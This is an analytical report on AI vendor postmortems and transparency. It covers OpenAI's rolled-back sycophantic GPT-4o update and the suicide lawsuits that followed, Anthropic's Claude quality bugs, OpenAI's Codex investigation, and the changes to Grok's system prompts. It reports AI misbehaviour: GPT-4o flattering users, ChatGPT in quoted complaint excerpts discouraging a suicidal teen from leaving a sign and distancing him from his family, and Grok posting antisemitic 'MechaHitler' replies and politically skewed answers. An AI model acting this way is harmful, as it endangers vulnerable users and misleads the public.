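Willison compared the document to a good postmortem of a service outage, and the comparison is mostly fair. OpenAI gives dates for the release, the discovery and the repair, and explains which layer failed and how the company responded. It also describes a mistake in its own judgement, which companies often leave out.

Other developers could learn from OpenAI's account by testing a combined update for side effects even when each part has passed alone, and by checking that a user trial doesn't reward the same thing as the training. They could also write a test for every behaviour their own rules forbid. If a flawed update is released, they could use a new system prompt to limit the damage while engineers restore the old model, which may take a day.

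The postmortem contains almost no numbers. OpenAI doesn't say how much more often the new version flattered people, how heavily it weighted user ratings, how many people took part in the trial or how many testers had doubts. Without these figures, other developers can't compare their own models with OpenAI's to see whether they have a similar problem.

OpenAI also didn't say how many people used the faulty version or how many acted on its advice. The figure in its first statement, 500 million weekly users, was for ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI acknowledged the risks to mental health but didn't say whether it had looked for people who had been harmed.

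Outsiders had little chance to fill these gaps. Neowin reported on launch day that developers could not yet reach the new version through OpenAI's programming interface, so anyone measuring the flattery had to do so in the app before the rollback. OpenAI didn't publish the change to the system prompt either. Willison suspected that the change had removed an instruction to match the user's "vibe", but he had no confirmation.

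The postmortem also covers only one update, although Altman had blamed "the last couple" of updates. The version that OpenAI restored may therefore have had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI called the restored version's responses "more balanced" but gave no measurements for either version.

OpenAI has since published such figures for a different behaviour. In a 2026 postmortem on its models' habit of mentioning goblins, it described removing a reward signal that favoured these mentions, and charted how often they appeared in real conversations from one model to the next. Flattery is harder to count than the word "goblin", but a company can still have people or another model rate a sample of answers for flattery.

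### What happened to the promises

OpenAI admitted that it had not properly announced the April update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce future updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of each one.

OpenAI had defended release notes with little detail before. In August 2024 it introduced another GPT-4o update with the words "Bug fixes and performance improvements", and said that describing changes in a model's behaviour was an unsolved research problem. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also called its updates an "artisanal, multi-person effort". A company may not know every way in which a new model differs from the old one. But OpenAI knew that it had added a reward signal based on user ratings for the April 2025 update, and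 it could have told users this without measuring how the model's behaviour had changed.

OpenAI's release notes up to August 2026 suggest that the company fairly often, but not always, kept its promise to announce updates. It listed even small changes of tone, such as a March 2026 update that reduced teasing phrases like "You'll never believe…" at the end of answers. In January 2026 it announced a change to the system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Before April 2025 it might well have made such changes without announcing them.

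There were at least two lapses. On June 6, 2025, five weeks after the postmortem, OpenAI wrote that it was withdrawing a version of its o4-mini model, released less than a week earlier, because automated monitoring had found an increase in flagged content. The notes have no entry for the release, so their first mention of the update was its withdrawal.

The other concerned how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned before it answered. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time for two settings, Standard and Light, and accidentally reduced it for a third, Extended. It made another small cut to Standard on February 3 and explained all the changes the next day. OpenAI took 25 days to disclose the January cuts to Standard and Light, which it had made on purpose, though it could not have announced the accidental cut before it knew about it. Users whose answers suddenly became less thorough would care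 little whether the cause was a model update or a time setting, though OpenAI might argue that a time setting is not an update to a model.

OpenAI did worse on its promise to communicate known limitations. The best example of what it had promised is the entry for a voice update of June 7, 2025, in which the company warned of variations in pitch and of rare hallucinated sounds that resembled advertisements or background music. Most later entries on changes in tone and style list only improvements. The company was still publishing dated entries in November 2026, on matters such as a payment feature and the retirement of older voice modes, according to *Mga note ng pag-release*, a partly Filipino edition of its newer release notes.

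OpenAI also promised to let problems of behaviour and personality block a release, and to include tests for sycophancy in the approval process. These commitments matter more to users' safety than the release notes do, but outsiders can hardly check them, because a company doesn't normally announce the updates it withholds. The o4-mini rollback is mildly encouraging because this time automated monitoring found the problem, though only after the release.

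### Raine v. OpenAI

On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco over GPT-4o's behaviour. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), filed by the law firm Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. Their legal claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

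Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents blame the design of GPT-4o from its launch in May 2024. They say OpenAI built several features to make users emotionally dependent, including "heightened sycophancy," persistent memory and human-like mannerisms.

OpenAI's release notes list no update to GPT-4o between March 27 and April 25, so if they are complete, the rollback restored the version that was in use when Adam died. A reader of an article by Lawdragon (2026), which the family's lawyers carry on their website, could easily conclude that OpenAI had instead withdrawn the version he used. The article begins with the rollback and correctly places it less than three weeks after his death.

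The complaint's most valuable contribution to the public record is its excerpts from the chat logs, which include the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies, some with the date and time. Neither the AI Incident Database nor OpenAI's postmortem has anything comparable. In one exchange, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions where someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. In another, after he said he felt close to his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of him that he let people see.

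The family's lawyers chose these extracts. In its answer of November 25, 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

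The two sides disagree more about the significance of ChatGPT's messages than about their content. The Raines accept that it sometimes mentioned crisis services, but call these mentions perfunctory and say that it then carried on with the conversation. A hundred referrals could be a serious effort to help or a standard line that a distressed teenager soon learned to ignore. A court would need the whole chat history to decide which, including what came directly after each referral.

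It would also need to know which model wrote each reply. Adam used ChatGPT regularly from September 2024, and OpenAI's notes list three updates to GPT-4o between then and his death. The replies he received therefore came from several versions, all called GPT-4o, and the notes describe their differences only roughly.

The complaint is much weaker evidence of what happened inside OpenAI. The Raines allege that Altman and others cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o to launch it sooner, and that the company's systems tracked their son's decline without stopping the conversations. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that he expected to prove to a jury that OpenAI had rushed a dangerous product to market. But the family makes its claims about other people's actions "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes but can't yet show. The family also sued up to ten employees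 and ten investors as "John Does" because it did not know who they were.

### The cases that followed

Seven more suits followed on November 6, 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". In its postmortem, OpenAI had acknowledged internal discussions about sycophancy in GPT-4o, but it didn't date them or say that anyone had advised against the 2024 launch. The admission makes the allegation a little more plausible without proving it. McGregor thinks company lawyers would prefer that such admissions not be published.

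On February 3, 2026, a judge grouped twelve cases, including the Raines', under one court. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026). The judge barred new motions about discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, and paused the cases until a trial judge took over. This delayed the stage most likely to produce OpenAI's internal records. The plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court to expect "terabytes" of data.

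Those lawyers also argued that their cases belonged together because they involved the same product "and even version". That may be true in that all of them concerned GPT-4o, but OpenAI counted five major updates to the model in its first year, one of which was so bad that the company withdrew it. To show that a particular fault harmed a particular person, the plaintiffs will probably have to match each conversation to the version that was live that day, which they can do reliably only with OpenAI's records.

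In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, because the state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The judge did not rule on fault. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on October 14.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the eight state complaints, which share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when it had reason to know they were not. They treat the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was trying to keep people using ChatGPT, and they also mention poor tax advice. Bernard and Hendrix collected publicly available copies of these complaints and of five private ones from the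 same week.

By December 1, 2026, the coordinated group in San Francisco had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The suits no longer concern only GPT-4o. One of the newest is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that he began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, more than a month after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from the product. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, has posted that complaint online too.

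No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. A central dispute in San Francisco is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. Under that law, a plaintiff can win by proving that a design was defective, without proving that the company was careless. If the court agrees with OpenAI, the families will have to rely more on their negligence claims and show what the company knew about GPT-4o and when. The test results that OpenAI left out of its postmortem could then become important evidence.

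## Anthropic's two postmortems on declining Claude quality

Anthropic published two long postmortems, in September 2025 and April 2026, about periods when Claude's answers got worse. It traced both declines to the software and settings around its models, whereas OpenAI blamed its flattering update on training. In each case three faults overlapped, and users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them.

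### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can get it directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the trouble began on August 5, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers. Engineers had configured those servers for an upcoming feature that would let Claude read up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once.

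At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which accidentally misrouted many more. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

The bug affected a larger share of people than of requests. About 30% of those who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one programmer could get poor answers repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing. Customers who used Claude through Amazon were much less affected, with misrouting peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and those who used it through Google were hardly affected.

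Anthropic doesn't explain why the long-context servers answered ordinary requests badly. Kellogg (2025) guessed in *Anthropic full postmortem* that the servers ran a differently trained version of the model.

The other two bugs came from changes Anthropic made on August 25 and 26, and both affected the selection of tokens in Claude's output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks one. The first bug, a faulty configuration on the TPU servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had this problem from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 had it until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

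The last bug could make the software drop the most probable token. Normally the software sorts the candidate tokens by probability and keeps the most likely ones until they add up to a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. Then it picks at random from those, favouring the likelier ones. For example, if someone asks when her tax return is due, the model might give "April" a probability of 97%, "May" 2% and "March" 0.5% (made-up figures). The software will nearly always pick "April". If a bug drops "April", it will usually pick "May", and she gets a date a month too late even though the model rated the correct month most likely.

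Anthropic had already seen a milder version of this fault. Its models calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which turns code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which it thought it no longer needed.

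But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and in certain configurations this method returned completely wrong results. The fault was hard to track down because turning on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear, and the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, even though it was slightly slower.

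Anthropic confirmed the dropped-token bug in Haiku 3.5 and believes it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company did not report what share of traffic this bug or the stray characters affected, so the 16% covers only the routing bug. Nobody outside the company can say what share of all answers was worse that month, or how much worse those answers were.

### Why the tests missed them

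Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, then releases it to a small group of users first. The evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, which Anthropic attributes partly to Claude often recovering from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding assistant may write a broken line, then fix it and pass the test, though a real user would have waited longer and perhaps paid more.

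Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. These had little chance of catching the problem at the start. If 0.8% of requests go wrong and every one of them fails the test, the average score falls by less than one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between runs. A test on a correctly configured server also can't detect that live requests are going to a different server.

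Privacy rules slowed the search. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. When someone complained on social media that Claude had become stupid, the engineers didn't get the conversation they needed to reproduce the fault. Most users would presumably still want these restrictions. Anthropic said it would build better tools for investigating complaints without weakening the restrictions.

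The complaints were also confusing, because each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Anthropic had no good way to connect them with its recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers didn't immediately link the increase to that day's load-balancing change.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. Willison (2025) welcomed the amount of detail Anthropic gave, but Kellogg called it "the minimum level of transparency" and thought users deserved more.

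### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published a second postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23, 2026), about a decline in Claude Code and two related products. The decline did not affect developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

On March 4, Anthropic chose to lower Claude Code's default reasoning effort from "high" to "medium". Claude Code had run Opus 4.6 at "high" since February, and some users complained that it thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, "medium" gave slightly worse results much faster. Anthropic told users about the change in a message in the product, and many soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added reminders that users could raise the setting, but most left it alone, and the company reversed the change on April 7. It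 hasn't published how much worse the results were in its tests.

By then a bug was also affecting Claude Code. While Claude works through a task, Claude Code keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic also holds recent conversations in a cache, a temporary store that makes the next request faster and cheaper. After a long pause, the cached copy is gone and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. The March 26 change was meant to make this cheaper by clearing the old reasoning once after an hour's pause.

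The bug kept clearing Claude's reasoning, so Claude continued the task with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. The constant deletions also made later requests miss the cache. Anthropic believes these misses explain separate complaints that people were using up their allowances faster than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

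The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after an hour's pause, which few automated tests are likely to include. Two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed the bug in most sessions, also made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later had two of its models review the faulty code again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

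Anthropic added the system prompt instruction on April 16 with the release of Opus 4.7, a wordier model than the one before. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, to about 100 words in final answers. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality. During its investigation, it ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure each one's effect. On one of these tests, the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

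That 3% is the only measured loss of quality in the postmortem. It comes from a single test, which Anthropic doesn't name, and it doesn't measure the effect of the lost reasoning, which may have been far worse for the users affected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they used. An average over all users would hide much of this variation.

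The promises Anthropic made in September 2025 evidently did not prevent the new failure. They mostly addressed server faults, and tests that send questions straight to a model would bypass the parts of Claude Code that had failed. This time Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the same version as the public, to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to be more gradual in releasing changes that might make Claude less capable.

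### How long users waited

Some of the intervals below are approximate because Anthropic gives exact dates for its changes but only rough dates for the complaints. Day counts start from the first fault.

| Event | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fault | August 5 | March 4 |
| First complaints | Early August (within days) | Soon after March 4 |
| Anthropic begins to investigate | Late August (about 3 weeks) | Early March (within days) |
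| Public acknowledgement | September 9 at the latest (35 days) | April 23 at the latest (50 days) |
| Full explanation | September 17 (43 days) | April 23 (50 days) |

Anthropic may have acknowledged the 2025 problem up to a week earlier than the table shows, because on September 9 it wrote that it had "opened an incident" the week before. Its 2026 postmortem mentions no earlier public admission that quality had fallen, except for the messages about the effort setting.

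In both postmortems, Anthropic says it could not at first tell the early reports from normal variation in feedback. This is quite believable, at least for August 2025. Users regularly complain about every chatbot, and the routing bug affected so few requests early that month that many of the first complaints may have had nothing to do with it. Those complaints therefore don't show that users found the bug within days and that Anthropic ignored them for three weeks.

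That excuse is weaker for March 2026, because Anthropic had just lowered the default reasoning effort and knew from its own tests that this made results slightly worse. When users then said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, the change was an obvious possible cause, yet Anthropic took 34 days to reverse it.

### Whether Anthropic believed its users

Users accused Anthropic of making Claude worse on purpose and of dismissing their complaints. The company has answered the first accusation more directly. In 2025 many suspected that it was saving money on computing, and Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic addressed this on its status page. In the September postmortem, the company denied that it ever reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", and in April it wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models.

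The detailed technical account of the 2025 bugs makes that denial fairly convincing, though outsiders can't inspect the servers to confirm it. The 2026 denial depends more on the word "models", because in March Anthropic left the trained model unchanged but chose to reduce how much reasoning the product did. It announced the change, and many users would share its reasons, since they had complained about the delays.

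Users' anger in April 2026 was more about being disbelieved. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints, and that several had cancelled their subscriptions. A senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks." After the postmortem, one user wrote that Anthropic had "pretended nothing was wrong", and another doubted that it had fixed everything.

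Anthropic's postmortem does not directly address this charge. In it, the company says it began investigating in early March, but neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. If that is right, the company took the complaints more seriously than users thought, but users could not see an internal investigation. Anthropic credited the people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible, and it reset usage limits for all subscribers.

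Anthropic might have avoided much of the bitterness with a short public notice in March saying that it had seen the complaints and could not yet reproduce them. The notice would also have shown later readers when the company first took the problem seriously.

### The status page and the postmortem

Anthropic used its status page during the 2025 case, although the problem was not an outage. The entry, *Model output quality* (2025), runs from September 9 to September 17, so it can be compared with the postmortem.

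On September 9 Anthropic wrote that it had found and resolved two separate issues. One matches the routing bug, which Anthropic said had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4. The postmortem later reported that the share reached 16% in the worst hour. The other matches the dropped-token bug in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic did not mention the stray Thai and Chinese characters, although a week earlier it had reversed the change that caused them. It said only that it was still looking into reports about Opus 4.1, one of the models that had produced the characters.

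The two records also give different end dates for the routing bug. On the status page, Anthropic reported that it had rolled out the fix and that the incident was over on September 4. According to the postmortem, Anthropic began deploying the fix on September 4 and finished the rollout to its own platforms only by September 16. Most users may have had the fix early, with only a few servers lagging behind. But someone who got a poor answer on September 10 and checked the status page would have ruled out this bug as the cause.

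So the postmortem is the better record of what happened, but the status page better shows what Anthropic told people at the time. The status page gives times to the minute and preserves an early, incomplete diagnosis that Anthropic could easily have left out of a polished account. The postmortem is dated September 17 but describes the rollout to Amazon's service as finished by September 18, so Anthropic probably edited it after publication. Anthropic also modified the April 2026 postmortem's page on October 18, nearly six months after publishing it, perhaps only as part of a redesign.

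The status page reports ordinary outages much faster. On June 16, 2026, requests to Claude's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail at 17:23 UTC, and Anthropic posted a notice six minutes later. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) gives the start and end times and an error rate of about 10%, but no cause. The cause of an outage may appear elsewhere. After an outage in December 2025, two engineers explained in a forum thread, also titled *Elevated errors across many models*, that a network routing mistake had sent traffic nowhere and had taken about 75 minutes to identify.

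Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) is about requests that failed on November 27, not worse answers. Anyone searching these pages for declines in answer quality has to read more than the titles.

### How often people notice first

The best figures on how vendors discover faults come from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the company's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. It covers hundreds of thousands of incidents that engineers had already brought under control in AI services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, and compares them with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. Company policy prevented the researchers from publishing exact counts.

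People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other services. These people included Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, so 38.3% is not the share that users found. Alarms from the monitors on AI services were false 11.0% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the other services.

Some of the difference is probably because the AI services were newer. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of software. Chen and colleagues note that when a service returns a bad answer without raising an error, users are often the ones who report it.

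Reports from people were also harder to act on. Engineers reassigned 14.3% of them to another team, compared with 9.3% of reports from monitors, and the reports from people took longer to resolve. AI incidents of all kinds took about 70% longer on average to bring under control than other incidents.

The researchers closely read a smaller set of severe incidents. Two researchers sorted the incidents by symptom, cause and repair, and agreed almost perfectly (kappa of about 0.9). Only 10.7% of the incidents involved poor answers, while most involved slow or unavailable services and failed deployments. The 38.3% figure therefore describes AI cloud services in general, and the share for declining quality may well be higher. Applying the figure to other companies today would also be risky, because all the data come from one company and end in early 2024.

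### OpenAI's search for ghosts in Codex

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming assistant, in autumn 2025. Users had said it had been getting worse since a new model launched on September 15. The team had seen no sign of this in its own use or its main product measurements, but it assigned some of its best engineers to the question full time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported the results on October 31.

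OpenAI told users about the plan a week before it had answers. It moved all of its staff to the same setup as the public, which Anthropic promised to do only in part six months later. It also improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. Users who sent feedback thus gave engineers conversations to examine, which eased the problem that had slowed Anthropic in 2025.

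The team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. Codex also lost accuracy when it summarised a long conversation several times to make room for more. A bug in how the software restricted the choice of tokens made Codex switch languages mid-sentence, much as Claude had done in August, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tibo also reported suspected causes that turned out not to be problems, such as two extra line breaks in the text sent to the model. Negative results like these are useful to other developers, but vendors rarely publish them.

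The investigation missed at least one fault. A user known as johnzfitch found that since October 1 Codex had been removing certain settings from the programs it ran on people's computers. Without these settings, some programs could no longer find the fast mathematical software they depended on and silently used slower software instead. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch reports that one test calculation ran about 11 times faster once the settings were restored. The fault affected only people with particular setups, to whom Codex just seemed slow.

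The user reported the cause on January 8, 2026. OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the first faulty release, and thanked the user by name in the release notes. The user could trace the fault to the change that introduced it because OpenAI publishes the code for the part of Codex that runs on people's own machines.

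## Grok's prompt changes and what vendor changelogs record

A public history of changes can help outsiders trace a fault in a system prompt, as it helped johnzfitch trace one in Codex. In May 2025, after two embarrassing changes to the instructions of its chatbot Grok, Elon Musk's AI company xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts with a history of changes. A third change in July showed that the published history had gaps.

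### Three bad changes in 2025

People can use Grok on its own website or by tagging @grok in a post on the social network X. On February 23, 2025, some users reported that its system prompt contained the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", and xAI confirmed this the same day, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). The users could see the instruction because xAI did not stop Grok from showing its system prompt.

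Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the employee, who had come from OpenAI, hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said Musk was not involved. Neither article dates the original change, so it is unclear how long Grok had been ignoring those sources.

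On Wednesday, May 14, Grok began answering harmless questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, xAI said the next evening that someone had changed the prompt without permission at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

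xAI quickly offered an explanation but did not say who had made the change, what the new wording was or how it had got through, as VentureBeat noted in *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Gizmodo guessed that Musk was responsible but admitted it had no proof.

xAI promised three remedies, which Engadget described in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It would stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, since the person responsible had got around the existing process. It would have a team watching for bad answers day and night. And it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where, in the company's words as quoted by IT-Online, the public could give feedback on "every prompt change that we make to Grok".

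The worst episode came on July 8, when Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases unprompted. xAI published its explanation late on Friday, July 11, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). That was about four days after the faulty change and three days after the company switched the bot off.

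This time xAI gave much more detail, in a statement copied in full on a Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some code that ran before the @grok bot, and the update accidentally added a set of old instructions to the prompt. xAI disabled the bot about 16 hours later, at 3:13 p.m. on July 8. Its engineers then ran experiments and identified three of the added lines as the cause. These were instructions to Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they made Grok echo whatever extremist views were already in a thread.

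xAI named no one responsible. It described how it normally tests Grok before a release, but not how this update had passed those tests or why the old instructions were still in the code. It also said that the fault had nothing to do with the underlying model. The developer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, found that hard to believe, because he thought a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into Nazism. The two claims may be compatible. The old instructions could have triggered the behaviour in a model that was unusually easy to push. Running the same lines on other companies' models would help to settle the question, but xAI reported no such test.

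### Comparing two versions of an instruction

Before May 2025, anyone who wanted to know Grok's instructions had to get Grok to recite them, which at best gave the current text. Since then, xAI has published the instructions on GitHub, which also keeps the older versions. Each saved change, called a commit, has a date and shows which lines the company removed and added.

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) collects several edits that xAI made to the "Ask Grok" prompt within one week. On July 9, the day after the antisemitic posts, xAI deleted a line saying that Grok "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. On July 12 it added a milder line, under which a response "can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated", which permits such claims without encouraging them. The two lines don't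 show why xAI made the changes or whether the new wording worked better.

The history also helped people explain changes they had already noticed. In early July, users complained that Grok had moved to the political right. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025), published on the morning of July 8, the programmer Lucas Hansen attributed the shift to a prompt change made the day before. In May, xAI had told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream media, and now it told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".

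New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, adding the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on subjects such as abortion.

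In the cases so far, this is the closest anyone outside a company has come to rerunning an earlier version of a deployed system. The reporters could restore the old instructions, but not necessarily the model or serving software used at the time. Still, they asked the same questions under different prompts, which provides much better evidence than a collection of screenshots. The version xAI sells to businesses, which lacks these instructions, also gave more neutral answers to the same questions, which suggests that the prompts caused much of the tilt.

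### Gaps in the published prompts

The repository lacks the most important text for investigating the July 8 posts. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending "people who are politically correct" does not appear anywhere in the published history. Before xAI explained the posts, he had studied the published prompt and guessed that the lines on biased media and politically incorrect claims were to blame. His guess was sensible given the available record, but xAI blamed other lines. The Decoder still attributes the episode to the published instruction.

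Willison called the manual process behind the repository "clearly not adequate" and suggested that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live. That would help with ordinary edits, but it might not have caught the July fault, because other code added the old instructions to the prompt. To cover such cases, a vendor would have to log the complete text that reaches the model.

xAI did better a few days later. On July 15 it announced fixes for two faults in the new Grok 4, described by Willison (2025). When someone asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" joke. When someone asked what it thought about a topic, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. xAI explained both faults on X and published the new instructions on GitHub, including one requiring Grok to rely on its "independent analysis". Readers had the date, the wording and the reason,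 though no measurement of how often either fault had occurred.

The explanations are scattered across posts on X, which are easy to lose. In February Babuschkin wrote that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them. He later deleted the post, so Willison could quote it only from a screenshot. Other writers have since confused the episodes. Neumann and colleagues apply xAI's phrase about unauthorised changes to July, although xAI used it in May, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) misdates the February episode to 2024.

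In November 2025 the institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, found that the repository contained prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, as well as the text that xAI places before developers' own instructions in the API. The institute's list does not include the prompts for Grok's personas, such as a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. Those became public only because Grok's website exposed them, as 404 Media reported in *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*.

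xAI's list of GitHub repositories shows the last change to the prompts on November 18, 2025, although the company was still updating other code there on September 10, 2026. People were using Grok 4.3 by July 2026. xAI very likely changed at least one prompt while releasing new models over those ten months, so it has almost certainly broken its promise to show the public every change.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish

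Anthropic now has the best public archive of system prompts. It has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, with entries going back to July, and has promised to log changes. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and three Chinese developers published none for their leading systems. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products.

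Anthropic's page lists dated texts but has no built-in way to compare them. Willison (2026) had Claude Code split the page into separate files with artificial commit dates, so that he could view the changes as he would on GitHub. For instance, Anthropic added a browsing tool to the prompt's list of products between Opus 4.6 in February and Opus 4.7 in April.

A passage in the Opus 5 prompt, which Willison quoted in August 2026, shows what a good entry contains. In it, Anthropic tells Claude that the company suspended access to two of its models on June 12 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1. The passage was included because these events happened after Claude's training data ends. A reader gets the model, the exact words and, in this case, the purpose. No test result shows how often Claude had denied the suspension before, or whether the passage fixed the problem. Developers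 rarely report systematic tests of their prompts, according to Neumann and colleagues.

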